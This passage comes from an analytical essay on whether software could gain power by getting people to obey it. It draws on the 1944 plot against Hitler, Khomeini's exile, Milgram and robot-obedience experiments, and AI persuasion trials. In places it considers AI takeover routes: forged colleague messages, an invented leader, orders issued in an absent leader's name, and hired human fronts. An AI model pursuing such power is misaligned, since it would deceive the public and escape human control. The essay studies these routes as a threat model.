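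The conspirators also never controlled the means of communication. General Erich Fellgiebel, who ran the army's signals, only partly succeeded in cutting off Hitler's headquarters. The specialists who were supposed to take over the radio in Berlin did not turn up. In the Bendlerblock, Wolfram Röhrig, the lieutenant in charge of the message centre, became suspicious and began to delay their messages. A general who gives orders by teleprinter depends on the person at the machine. It would have helped Stauffenberg a great deal to have the advantages of software that ran the network itself, which would not have needed Röhrig and could have been in East Prussia and Berlin at the same time.

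### Major Remer takes a telephone call

The most important troops in Berlin belonged to a guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer, a decorated front-line officer and a fanatical Nazi. Remer and Schlee, one of his company commanders, wrote their reports (published in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, 1954) in the three days after the coup, when both had good reason to exaggerate how early they had seen through it.

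General Paul von Hase, the city commandant and a conspirator, gave Remer his orders in person. Hase told him that Hitler had had an accident and that the army had taken over executive power. Remer was to seal off the government quarter so tightly that not even generals and ministers could get through. By his own account, Remer was uneasy from the start. Nobody gave him anything in writing, and he overheard a conversation about arresting Goebbels, but he carried out the order. Hase had expected him to and, according to Heinemann, thought Remer was "safe" as long as he believed what he had been told.

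One of Remer's lieutenants, Hans Hagen, worked for Goebbels's propaganda ministry in civilian life. Hagen thought, probably mistakenly, that he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in uniform, and he suspected a military coup. Remer let him go to Goebbels to find out. Goebbels sent for Remer, who went even though Hase told him to stay where he was. Goebbels assured Remer that Hitler was unhurt and put him through to headquarters. Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer, who had received a medal from Hitler in person the year before, said he did. Hitler then put Remer under his direct command and told him to crush all resistance.

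After the call, Remer, a major, no longer obeyed Hase, a general. When Hase ordered him to report that night, Remer replied that he was acting on Hitler's instructions and suggested that Hase come to him instead, with two sergeants as an escort. Hase came, and Remer's men kept him in a room until the security service took him away.

The call deprived the conspirators of their best troops but did not defeat them. Goebbels's house was about ten minutes' walk from the Bendlerblock, but Heinemann points out that Remer's first soldiers did not reach the Bendlerblock until nearly midnight. By then some of Olbricht's own staff had ended the coup. Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber and a few colleagues had heard the radio bulletins and asked Olbricht what was going on. He had no convincing answer, so they collected weapons and overpowered the conspirators. Heinemann examined the personnel files of three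 of these men and found ordinary staff officers, none of whom had stood out for his ideology. He thinks they may have acted out of ambition, loyalty to their oath, hurt at not having been trusted, or fear of what would happen to anyone on the wrong side.

Being in the same building helped the conspirators surprisingly little. Colonel Mertz's orders in person had less influence on Schlee than a voice on the telephone had on Schlee's commander. Earlier in the evening, Mertz had told Schlee not to carry out his battalion's orders and not to leave the room. When Mertz stepped into Olbricht's office, Schlee ran downstairs and out of the building.

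### Paris, Vienna and the districts that waited

The conspirators did best in Paris, where soldiers arrested the leaders of the SS and its security service. The military governor, Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, belonged to the plot and had prepared the arrests in advance. His men were obeying their usual commander, so they didn't have to believe a strange message from Berlin. But Stülpnagel's superior, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander-in-chief in the west, had known about the conspiracy and wavered. Once he learned that Hitler was alive, he refused to go on, and the arrests came to nothing.

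Vienna is better evidence for the power of a written order. Heinrich Kodré, the chief of staff there, does not seem to have been part of the plot. He believed the messages were genuine, and officers summoned local party and SS leaders to headquarters and detained them. Commanders in Prague and Kassel also followed some of the orders for a few hours. These men acted on text from a distant office because it came through the right channel, in the right form, and from people entitled to send it.

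Most of the other district headquarters did very little. Their staffs needed time to decode the messages, and Heinemann says that the announcement of Hitler's death reached them together with the radio report that he had survived. Counter-orders from Hitler's headquarters were also arriving. A commander could be hanged for choosing the wrong side, so it was safer to spend another hour on the telephone.

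But a district commander who waited until he was sure in practice sided with Hitler, because the conspirators needed hundreds of officers to do something extraordinary that evening, while Hitler mostly needed them to carry on as usual. Anyone who tries to take power through other people's obedience has this disadvantage against whoever already holds it.

### How the officers checked their orders

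A false order worked until its recipient reached somebody the conspirators did not control. Fromm did so almost at once by telephoning Keitel, who had been standing near Hitler when the bomb went off. Remer took about three hours and needed the help of Hagen, Goebbels and Hitler. In the meantime, he told his officers to obey only his orders. When someone telephoned to demand a guard on behalf of a general, Remer answered that a general who was not his superior could not give him orders. His rule stopped outsiders from commanding the battalion directly, but anyone who persuaded Remer would gain control of all of it.

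Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording, so recognising Hitler's voice would be much weaker evidence today. But Remer had another reason to trust the call. He was in Goebbels's house, and Goebbels, whom he knew to be the real minister, had placed it. A forger would have had to fool Goebbels as well or take over the telephone line. A very capable AI might be able to do either, but it would be much more work than copying a voice.

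Remer could not prove to others that he had spoken to Hitler. His adjutant tried to win over a tank unit that had stopped nearby, but a colonel had just told its commander to take orders only from General Heinz Guderian, and that anyone who disobeyed would be shot. The adjutant said that Remer had instructions from Hitler personally, but this did not settle the matter, and another officer had to drive to the tanks' assembly point to find out whose side they were on. Hitler dealt with this problem at one in the morning by speaking to the whole country on the radio. In TracesOfWar's *Hitler's radio proclamation about the assassination attempt on 20 July 1944*, the first reason he gives for the broadcast is "So that you hear my voice".

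Heinemann notes that even Hitler's headquarters believed for a long time that Fromm was behind the orders going out in his name, when he was the conspirators' prisoner. Hitler had already replaced Fromm with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and forbidden anyone to carry out Fromm's instructions when Fromm gave an order of his own. After Herber's group released him, he announced that a court martial had condemned Stauffenberg, Olbricht, Mertz and Stauffenberg's adjutant to death. Schlee chose a lieutenant and ten non-commissioned officers, who shot the four men in the courtyard.

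Granted power therefore depends on what people believe about an office, and they can be wrong about who holds it. Software that nobody had appointed could exploit such a mistake, like the pupil with the head teacher's password, but only while the recipients stayed deceived. How long that must last depends on the order. Fromm needed his firing squad for a few minutes, whereas Stauffenberg needed the army to believe his story for days, and people began to doubt it within hours.

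### Coups as contests over expectations

Jander thinks the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". They assumed the army would act automatically once they gave the right order, but each officer was also trying to guess what the others would do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, builds a general theory on that kind of guessing. He studied 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Sutton's review praises the quality of the data and says that much of the original research took place in Ghana. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more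 popular side wins. Officers join whichever side they expect to succeed, which makes that side more likely to succeed.

A little arithmetic shows why so many commanders waited in 1944. Suppose an officer gains *g* if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses *l* if he joins one that fails, and neither gains nor loses by staying out. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of success, he should join only when

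p > l / (g + l)

If being hanged is nine times as bad as a promotion is good, he needs to be more than 90% sure that the coup will succeed before he joins. (He might need less if the conspirators would punish him for staying out.) But *p* depends mainly on how many others join, and they are making the same calculation about him. Almost all of the same army can therefore join a coup, or leave the conspirators alone in their office, even if every officer's private opinions are the same in both cases.

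This is why broadcasts matter so much in Singh's account. A commander who receives a teleprinter message can't tell whether his neighbours have received it or what they make of it, whereas a radio broadcast reaches all the commanders, and each knows that the others have heard it too. Seizing the station also shows that the plotters are strong enough to do so. Coup leaders typically use their first broadcast to suggest that nearly the whole army supports them and only a few stragglers are holding out. In July 1944 only Hitler's side had the radio, so every bulletin lowered *p* for thousands of officers at once.

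Singh divides coup attempts by their leaders' rank. Attempts from the top of the army succeeded roughly two thirds of the time, those from the middle rather less than half, and those from the bottom less than a third. Generals can call other commanders to a meeting or send instructions through the normal channels, and people assume that a general has allies. Sergeants usually have to fight their way into a radio station before anyone takes them seriously. The July conspirators don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Olbricht was a general, but he ran an office. Witzleben had no command, and Stauffenberg was a colonel who had to use Fromm's name.

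The differences in success support the critics of the argument from dictators, since the same announcement is much more effective from a senior officer. Software would start in a weaker position than the sergeants, because it has neither rank nor rifles. But Singh's explanation for the differences supports the defenders. If rank works by changing what officers expect of each other, then anything else that changes those expectations could have some of the same effect. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares this to surrounding a hesitant politician with your own supporters until he thinks that everyone else has already decided. An AI could try this with messages that seemed to come from dozens of an officer's colleagues, though he could discover the deception by phoning one of them.

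Capozza warns in *When Coups Win* against reading too much into success rates. Plotters choose when to launch a coup, and they move once the odds seem good enough to justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore reflects their willingness to take risks more than the regime they attacked. A sergeant who expects arrest next week may gamble on poor odds, while a general with a comfortable post waits for good ones. If so, part of the gap in success rates between ranks comes from patience, and software might be very patient.

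Capozza's own model is less encouraging for an AI. In it, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity. Extra numbers add nothing, so a large crowd outside the palace does not count as a small coup. The audience of billions that Russell treats as AI's great advantage would be worth nothing when a few dozen officers decide. That follows partly from how Capozza set up the model, and crowds have sometimes changed soldiers' minds. July 1944 also suggests that proximity matters less than command, since Hitler, who was in East Prussia, defeated plotters who worked down the corridor from the officers they needed.

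## Khomeini in exile: leading a revolution from another country

Hitler could stop a coup by telephone because he already held the highest offices in Germany. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior Shia cleric, led his followers from abroad while he was still gaining power, which none of the three rulers Ord names did. The Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, deported Khomeini in 1964. Khomeini returned on 1 February 1979, about two weeks after the Shah had left. In exile he had no army and no government post, and most of the people in Iran who acted on his words knew them from a recording, a leaflet or somebody else's report. He is therefore a better example for the acquisition claim than the rulers its defenders usually cite.

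### Tapes, telephones and photocopies

Khomeini spent most of his exile in Najaf, a shrine city in Iraq, where at first he mostly taught religious law. In *Khomeinism*, Abrahamian (1993) counts no more than fourteen political pronouncements in the first six years. In early 1970 Khomeini gave seventeen lectures against monarchy and against clerics who stayed out of politics, and followers circulated them in Iran as a book. By late 1978 he was issuing declarations every day.

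Other people had to get Khomeini's words into Iran. Vakili-Zad (1990), in *Organization, Leadership and Revolution*, describes how pilgrims visiting Najaf smuggled tapes and papers home. The Islamic Coalition Councils, an underground group Khomeini had founded in 1963, copied and distributed them. The group also planned demonstrations and collected money from merchants and shopkeepers. After his son Mostafa died in October 1977, Khomeini wrote a letter calling on the army to liberate the country, and hundreds of thousands of copies went round Iran. Time's *The Unknown Ayatullah Khomeini* quotes a Tehran professor who said Iranians were fighting autocracy "by means of Xerocracy".

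In September 1978 the Shah's government got Iraq to demand that Khomeini give up politics or leave. He told the Iraqis that he would keep issuing statements and recording cassettes. Kuwait turned him away at its border, so on 6 October he flew to France, which did not require a visa from Iranians, according to The Standard's *The French village where Ayatollah Khomeini fomented Iran's revolution*. He soon settled in Neauphle-le-Château, a village 40 kilometres west of Paris.

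The move made it easier for him to communicate with Iran, because telephone connections were much better from France than from Najaf. Associated Press' *Khomeini launched a revolution from a sleepy French village* describes how his aides recorded his statements and sent the tapes to Iran. They also read messages over the telephone to supporters in Iranian towns, who passed them on. Jean-Claude Cousseran, a French diplomat in Tehran at the time, said that Iran never blocked the calls. The French offered to expel Khomeini, but the Shah declined, apparently because he didn't want him any closer to Iran. The Shah controlled the telephone exchanges and let Khomeini use them for four months, whereas one suspicious lieutenant in a message centre had delayed Stauffenberg for hours.

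### What he asked people to do

The protests had begun in January 1978, when a semi-official newspaper published an article insulting Khomeini. Seminary students in the holy city of Qom demonstrated, and security forces shot some of them. Shia Muslims hold a commemoration forty days after a death, so each round of killings led to another round of demonstrations. On 29 March, people protested in about 55 cities.

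In most of his messages, Khomeini told people to keep going. *The Islamic Revolution, 1978-79*, a chapter of an admiring biography by Hamid Algar, quotes several of them. In September he urged Iranians not to slacken "for a minute" and called their demonstrations a form of worship. On 23 November he declared it a religious duty to oppose the military government that the Shah had just appointed. Muharram was about to begin, the month when Shias mourn the Prophet's grandson Hosayn, who died rebelling against a ruler they consider a usurper. Thousands defied the curfew in white shrouds to show they were ready to die, and soldiers shot many of them. Algar reports that a million people marched in Tehran on the ninth day of the month and more than two million on the tenth.

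Some of his instructions went beyond telling people to persist. By late December, the oil workers' strike had left Iranians short of heating fuel. Khomeini appointed a committee under Mehdi Bazargan, an engineer and longtime opponent of the Shah. The committee went to the oilfields and persuaded strikers to produce enough oil for domestic use. In January, the head of the council standing in for the Shah flew to Paris to seek a compromise, but Khomeini refused to see him until he resigned.

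The Shah, who was secretly ill with cancer, left Iran on 16 January. Khomeini landed in Tehran on 1 February and four days later named Bazargan head of a provisional government, though the Shah's last prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, was still in office. When Bakhtiar announced a curfew for the afternoon of 10 February, Khomeini told people to ignore it. Air force technicians had already mutinied, and civilians were taking weapons from the barracks. The next day the military commanders declared the army neutral, and Bakhtiar's government collapsed.

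Khomeini was in Tehran when the army gave up, but the strikes, the largest marches and the Shah's departure all came while he was still abroad, leading the revolution by telephone.

### What he had before he left

Khomeini was 62 when the Shah deported him. He came from a landed family of clerics and had taught at the main seminary in Qom since the 1930s. Some of his students became preachers who opposed the Shah from their own mosques. In 1961 he published a book on religious questions. Abrahamian says that by then every senior cleric needed to have published such a book to be recognised as a grand ayatollah.

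A senior Shia cleric like Khomeini has authority in the same sense as a head teacher. Ordinary believers choose a senior cleric and follow his religious rulings, whether or not they could defend each one themselves. They also pay him religious taxes, which he receives as a deputy of the Twelfth Imam, who Shia believe is the rightful leader of all Muslims and has been in hiding since the ninth century. The cleric's income and standing come from believers rather than from the government, so the Shah couldn't end Khomeini's power by appointing a replacement, as Stalin could end Yezhov's by giving his job to Beria. As long as believers followed him, Khomeini had the same rank in a French village as in Qom.

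Khomeini was also famous for defying the Shah. In June 1963 he attacked the Shah in a sermon, and security forces arrested him two days later. Crowds rioted in the major cities, and troops fired on them. After his release he gave a speech denouncing a law that exempted American military advisers from Iranian justice, and this time the Shah expelled him. Abrahamian thinks the speech and the deportation made him the leading ayatollah opposed to the regime, because the others complained or compromised while he kept denouncing it.

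But learning and rank had not been enough to make Khomeini a political leader earlier. Until 1961 the head of the clergy was Ayatollah Borujerdi, who wanted clerics to stay out of politics. Abrahamian describes Khomeini as Borujerdi's close assistant, who mostly obeyed him. Kurzman (1998), in *Organizational Opportunity and Social Movement Mobilization*, writes instead that Borujerdi kept Khomeini under something close to house arrest. On either account, Khomeini had to wait until Borujerdi died and nobody of equal standing replaced him. In the earlier notation, Khomeini's *p* improved a great deal between 1960 and 1962, while his *s* presumably stayed much the same.

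Vakili-Zad counts about 80,000 community mosques in Iran, each with its own money and congregation. The Shah's police had crushed the secular parties, so by the 1970s the mosques were the only nationwide network the opposition could use. Khomeini did not control them in 1964, however, and historians disagree about how his followers later gained control.

### Director or symbol

Algar calls Khomeini "the operational leader of the revolution" and says he took all the key decisions himself. One villager told The Standard that Khomeini had organised it all from Neauphle. But Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, one of his closest aides there and later president of Iran, told the Associated Press that he and some friends wrote or vetted the messages, based on what they heard Iranians wanted. Bani-Sadr fell out with Khomeini in 1981 and may exaggerate his own part. If he is right, though, Khomeini was partly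 telling the crowds to do what they already had in mind. *Preparing for the ‘79 Revolution from Paris*, a chapter of a Leiden University dissertation, finds that workers played no role in Khomeini's political language until late 1978. Strikes were spreading through the country by then, so he may well have been following the strikers rather than leading them.

Vakili-Zad gives most of the credit to organisation. The riots of 1963 were spontaneous and ended in two days. By 1975 Khomeini's supporters had set up religious councils all over Iran, often disguised as Quran-reading classes, which met even at air force bases. Mosque preachers, religious students and lay organisers then started and led almost all the demonstrations in Khomeini's name. Khomeini himself credited the mosques in a 1979 speech that Fordham University reproduces.

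Kurzman agrees that the mosques mattered but denies that they were ready for the movement to use. Most senior clerics were reluctant to join, and a former seminarian estimated that only 40% of the students in Qom were activists on the eve of the revolution. In July 1978 protesters held a sit-in at the house of Ayatollah Hussein Khadimi, the 90-year-old senior cleric of Isfahan. He begged them to go home, and they did, but a much larger group came back the next month, and a younger cleric allied with Khomeini wrote to Khadimi practically ordering him to welcome them. People had to carry out this takeover in person, in one house and mosque after another. The Middle East Institute describes young militants among them who intimidated their rivals and made the movement look bigger than it was.

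The Shah's government also helped Khomeini. Vakili-Zad argues that by attacking him in the press in January 1978, the government singled him out as the leader of the opposition, ahead of the secular politicians and the other ayatollahs.

In a later article, *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, Kurzman (2004) argues that people in a revolution act mostly on guesses about what everyone else will do, and that these guesses can change very quickly. This is close to Singh's theory of coups, and it suggests that Khomeini's role was somewhere between commander and symbol. He could do for marchers what a radio broadcast does for officers in a coup: get people who were already willing to act to do so on the same day, for which fame is more useful than eloquence.

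The evidence is too thin to say exactly how much he directed. Kurzman (1995), in *Historiography of the Iranian Revolutionary Movement, 1977–79*, complains that more than fifty books and a hundred articles in English had produced a lot of grand theory without a solid factual basis. Most plausibly, local organisers ran the protests and Khomeini made a few large decisions, above all to reject every compromise. The oil committee is the best evidence that he could direct people, because he was asking strikers to do something they were not already doing, though Bazargan's committee still had to go and talk to them.

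### A known voice and an invented one

People could still see Khomeini while he was in exile. Hundreds of visitors watched him speak under an apple tree in Neauphle, and reporters from around the world photographed him. Someone in Iran who doubted that a cassette was genuine could ask a local preacher who had studied with him. Software that has never had a body or a past would have no such witnesses.

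Exile put Khomeini out of the Shah's reach, an advantage that software would share. The Shah could arrest him in 1963, when he was still in Iran. In exile, as Vakili-Zad points out, he was relatively safe from the pressure that made many of his colleagues compromise. But a man who tells others to face gunfire while he is safe abroad can expect to be asked why he isn't there himself. Khomeini had an answer, because he had already gone to prison for defying the Shah, and many Iranians believed that the Shah's secret police had killed his son. Years earlier, he had publicly given the kind of pledge that only someone with a body can give.

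His followers seem to have cared less about who composed the sentences. If Bani-Sadr's account is right, they risked their lives for statements that aides had partly written, because Khomeini approved them and spoke or signed them. A language model could have done the aides' work, and perhaps predicted better what Iranians wanted to hear. But its influence would have depended on Khomeini's authority, and he could have stopped using the model whenever he liked. Bani-Sadr helped to write Khomeini's statements and became president of Iran after the revolution, but he had to flee to Paris when he lost Khomeini's favour.

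Iran has recently had a leader whom the public could not hear. Mojtaba Khamenei became Supreme Leader in 2026 after an attack killed his father, Ali Khamenei. The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) reported that by July he had communicated only through written statements. Officials said he stayed out of sight for security reasons, while many Iranians wondered whether he was fit to govern. The government later released a clip of him lasting less than fifteen seconds, with no date or place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. In September, i24NEWS's *Iran’s unseen Supreme Leader fuels doubts as hard-liners expand influence* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that his long absence had raised doubts about who was running the country.

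Mojtaba Khamenei also had less of a record than his predecessors. His father had been a prominent opponent of the Shah and then president, whereas he had never held a government post, according to Radio Farda's profile of him (2026). The state kept working, so an office can evidently function for months on written statements alone. But when nobody can check who writes them, power may move to the people who deliver them. An AI that issued orders in an absent leader's name could benefit from this, and so could any official who relayed those orders to the public.

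Some of what Iranians saw in Khomeini was their own invention. Followers gave him the title of Imam, which, as Endeavors explains, set him apart from other leaders. In late November 1978 a rumour spread that his face was visible in the moon, and people gathered on rooftops to look. Talebi, in *From the Moon to Television*, tells of a woman whose neighbours said that only people with pure hearts could see him. She assured them that she could, then ran down to her basement in tears and whispered to her daughter that she had lied. The same social pressure might lead people to follow a leader who doesn't exist.

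A smaller movement has rallied behind a leader who almost certainly did not exist. English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 signed their threatening letters with the name of General Ludd. The name frightened employers and gave scattered groups a common identity. But any group could write a letter from Ludd, and no other group had to obey it. He could not have turned down a compromise or told strikers to restart the pumps, because nobody could tell which of his letters were real.

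Unlike Ludd, software could answer questions, keep track of its promises and prove with a digital signature that all its messages came from the same author. In time it might earn trust under an invented name, as Nakamoto did. If Khomeini was mainly a symbol around whom people coordinated, an invented leader could probably have filled part of his role, at least until someone exposed the invention.

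An invented leader could not easily have gained Khomeini's authority as a cleric. A cleric's standing depended on who had taught him and whom he had taught, so an ayatollah whom nobody in Qom had met would have aroused suspicion. A movement whose members ask less about their leaders' pasts, such as one that forms online, would be easier to deceive, but its members might also be less willing to put on white shrouds and walk towards soldiers.

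## Obeying orders from a telephone, a robot or a chatbot

The transfer claim is about software, but the leaders in the historical cases who gained real power were all people whom some of their followers had met. Psychologists have tested whether people also follow instructions from someone absent or something artificial, starting in the early 1960s with an experimenter who left the room and gave his orders by telephone.

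### The experimenter leaves

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told volunteers they were in a memory study. As the "teacher", each volunteer had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In Milgram's baseline version, the learner mentioned a heart condition, later shouted to be let out, and finally stopped answering. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter sitting a few feet away told him to go on. Of 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts.

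Milgram then tried a version in which the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, left the laboratory and gave the rest of his orders by telephone. Only 9 of 40 men went to the end. Several others told the experimenter they were raising the voltage but kept pressing the lowest switch. When a man refused to go on, the experimenter could often get him to start again by coming back into the room.

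The lies suggest that leaving the room mattered partly because the experimenter could no longer see what people did. Milgram changed the experimenter's closeness and his surveillance at the same time, so the result can't separate their effects. If surveillance mattered most, software with a camera in the room would restore much of the obedience without having a body.

The telephone version may also have involved less telephoning than its name suggests. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to Milgram's notes in the Yale archive. They describe an experimenter who told the teacher to carry on alone and left a number where the teacher could reach him, so some of the 40 men may never have heard an order over the line. In another version the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 men followed them to the end. A tape recorder from 1962 could not answer a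 question or argue with anybody, yet it did at least as well as the telephone. (The difference between 9 and 15 is small enough to be chance.)

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 subjects, and found that 33% obeyed fully when the experimenter was away for part of the session, compared with 46% when he stayed. This gap is much smaller than the one between Milgram's telephone and standard versions, but it remained after they allowed for other differences between the versions. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a more recent experiment by Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, which assigned 160 people to four conditions, also found more obedience when the authority was close by.

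Two of Milgram's less famous versions bear more directly on whether people obey someone because of his appointed position. In one, the experimenter was called away and put another volunteer, secretly an actor, in charge of choosing the shocks. Eleven of 20 men obeyed him to the end. In the other, the actor suggested the same sort of shocks but the experimenter had not given him the job, and only 4 of 20 went along. The appointment seems to have more than doubled obedience, but Haslam and colleagues think obedience fell in the second version mainly because nobody gave a firm instruction to raise the voltage. With only twenty men in each group, either explanation could be right.

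Disagreement between superiors greatly reduced obedience. When one experimenter told the men to continue and another told them to stop, only 4 of 20 continued. The officers who received two sets of orders in July 1944 were in a similar position.

### What the subjects thought they were doing

Milgram's famous results are less solid than they seem. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* uses an unpublished analysis by his assistant, Taketo Murata, who compared the shocks subjects gave with whether they had believed the shocks were real. In 18 of the experiment's 23 versions, subjects who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. Some of the obedience therefore came from people who suspected that nobody was getting hurt. But subjects who had given strong shocks had a motive to claim afterwards that they hadn't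 been fooled, and some sweated, stammered or laughed uncontrollably, which suggests that they believed the shocks were real.

Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes the most prominent recent theory, "engaged followership". On this view, people did harm willingly because they thought it served a good cause, in this case science.

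Recordings of the sessions fit that theory badly. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to follow five steps, such as reading out the question and announcing the voltage. None of the fully obedient subjects did this correctly throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Subjects who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs. Someone who cared about the memory study would presumably have let the learner hear the question. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect that the experimenter, who sat by and rarely corrected anyone, was in effect coercing people.

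If people obeyed for the sake of science, an AI could get them to obey without having a body, by finding a cause they already respected. If they obeyed because a man in the room silently expected them to, the AI would need some substitute for him.

### Robots, a server and ChatGPT

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, used a robot as the experimenter and replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants had to rename computer files in batches that grew from ten files to five thousand. For some, the experimenter was a person in a lab coat. For others, it was Nao, a small, child-like robot that sat on a desk while a hidden researcher controlled what it said. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers told participants twice that they could quit whenever they liked. Anyone who objected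 was verbally urged to continue, and the session ended after 80 minutes or five objections.

*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) added a disc-shaped robot and a computer server with lights and a voice. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) returned to Milgram's electric shocks. In that study, 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor, and the experiment stopped at the tenth button, marked 150 volts, to comply with today's ethical rules. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), a study in Poland, again compared a robot with a human supervisor.

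Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people would follow a chatbot's rule with no machine in the room. They showed 977 Americans twenty coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took twelve seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody punished them for ignoring it. Some participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others read that another user of the same website had.

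| Experiment | What obeying involved | Human in charge | Machine in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | The same | 86% | 46% humanoid, 38% disc, 50% server |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressing ten shock buttons | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues | A tedious task | 75% | 63% |
| Suri and colleagues | Losing money by waiting | 63.9% | 64.3% |

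People obeyed the server, which had no face or arms, about as often as the robot that had both, which counts against the disembodiment objection. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of a machine's shape on obedience and suspect that obedience depended on how much authority people thought the machine had. With groups this small, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The equal figures for shocks are weak evidence that the two authorities are equally strong. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, two people in each group refused, none before the seventh button. Most of Milgram's subjects also got as far as 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. When nearly everyone obeys, an experiment can hardly detect that one authority is weaker than another, and with twenty people per group it would often miss a difference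 of 20 percentage points.

Human supervisors usually got more work out of people than robots did when people were freer to give up. In experiments by Kerstin Haring and colleagues, military cadets searched blurry radar images for targets until they chose to stop, while a coach urged them on. They lasted about 28 minutes with a human coach and between 8 and 11 with a robot, even though cadets are training to follow orders. In the Polish study of tedious work, people also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, SWPS University reports. Such half-hearted work, which resembles what Milgram's subjects did when they pressed the lowest switch, would be a serious problem for an AI that needed people to build something complicated.

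People in the coin experiment followed a rule from ChatGPT about as often as one from a human, but the human was an anonymous stranger with no authority. In earlier experiments with the same task, where the researchers set the rule, about 58% of people followed it. The source of the rule therefore seems to have made little difference, and participants were probably responding to the rule itself rather than to anyone's authority. That might be more useful to software than authority would be, since anyone can write a rule. But following this rule only meant waiting and giving up about a dollar.

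People may also obey a machine because the order suits them. *When Humans Obey AI* describes six studies, with 972 participants, used to develop a questionnaire measuring how readily someone defers to AI. In the last study, a GPT-4o chatbot acted as the experimenter and told people to cheat when reporting the roll of a die. Those who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more. They also tended to score higher on traits such as narcissism and ruthlessness, and the paper proposes that some people obey AI out of submission while others use it to get what they want. Being told to cheat gives people who already want to cheat an excuse. Many of the officials who exceeded Stalin's quotas also had something to gain from obeying.

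### Whose authority the machines had

In all these experiments, researchers recruited the participants, paid most of them, sat them down in front of the robot or the screen and explained what it was for. In the file-renaming experiment, the researchers said they were helping the engineering department test a new robot. Cormier and colleagues noted that some participants may have attributed the robot's authority to a person behind it, and that others may have assumed it was malfunctioning when its instructions were strange. The experiments therefore show that people will often accept a machine as the representative of an institution, which makes it more believable that an AI could run an office through which people already take orders. They provide much less evidence that people would obey a program that contacted them as a stranger with nobody behind it.

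The institution doesn't have to be famous. Milgram moved one version of his experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial city nearby, and said that a private research firm, which he had invented, was running it. Even so, 19 of 40 men went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 at Yale, and when Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together, they found no reliable effect of the setting. One Bridgeport subject wrote afterwards that he should have checked whether these people were legitimate.

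This is good evidence for the transfer claim, probably the best in Milgram's work. The invented firm got people to obey with a letterhead, a small fee and a rented room, all of which software with money could arrange. But the firm also had a man in the room to give the orders. An AI would have to hire someone to do that, and he could wonder about his employer.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

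In the acquisition claim, power starts with convincing people who are free to walk away, which obedience experiments can't test. Science and Nature each published a large set of persuasion trials in December 2025.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), first released in July 2025 and later published in *Science*, covers 76,977 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making the models larger or tailoring the message to the individual helped less. The successful methods worked by getting the model to produce more information, but they also made its statements less accurate.

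In the Nature trials, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points. Hitler's visits in April 1932 gained him about one percentage point, but that figure is for votes across whole counties, including those of people who did not attend. The chatbot figures are for stated preferences among people who had agreed to talk to a chatbot.

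Since then, AI has beaten some of the best human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations of about 15 minutes, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI moved them 4.6 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies reliably did better than the AI.

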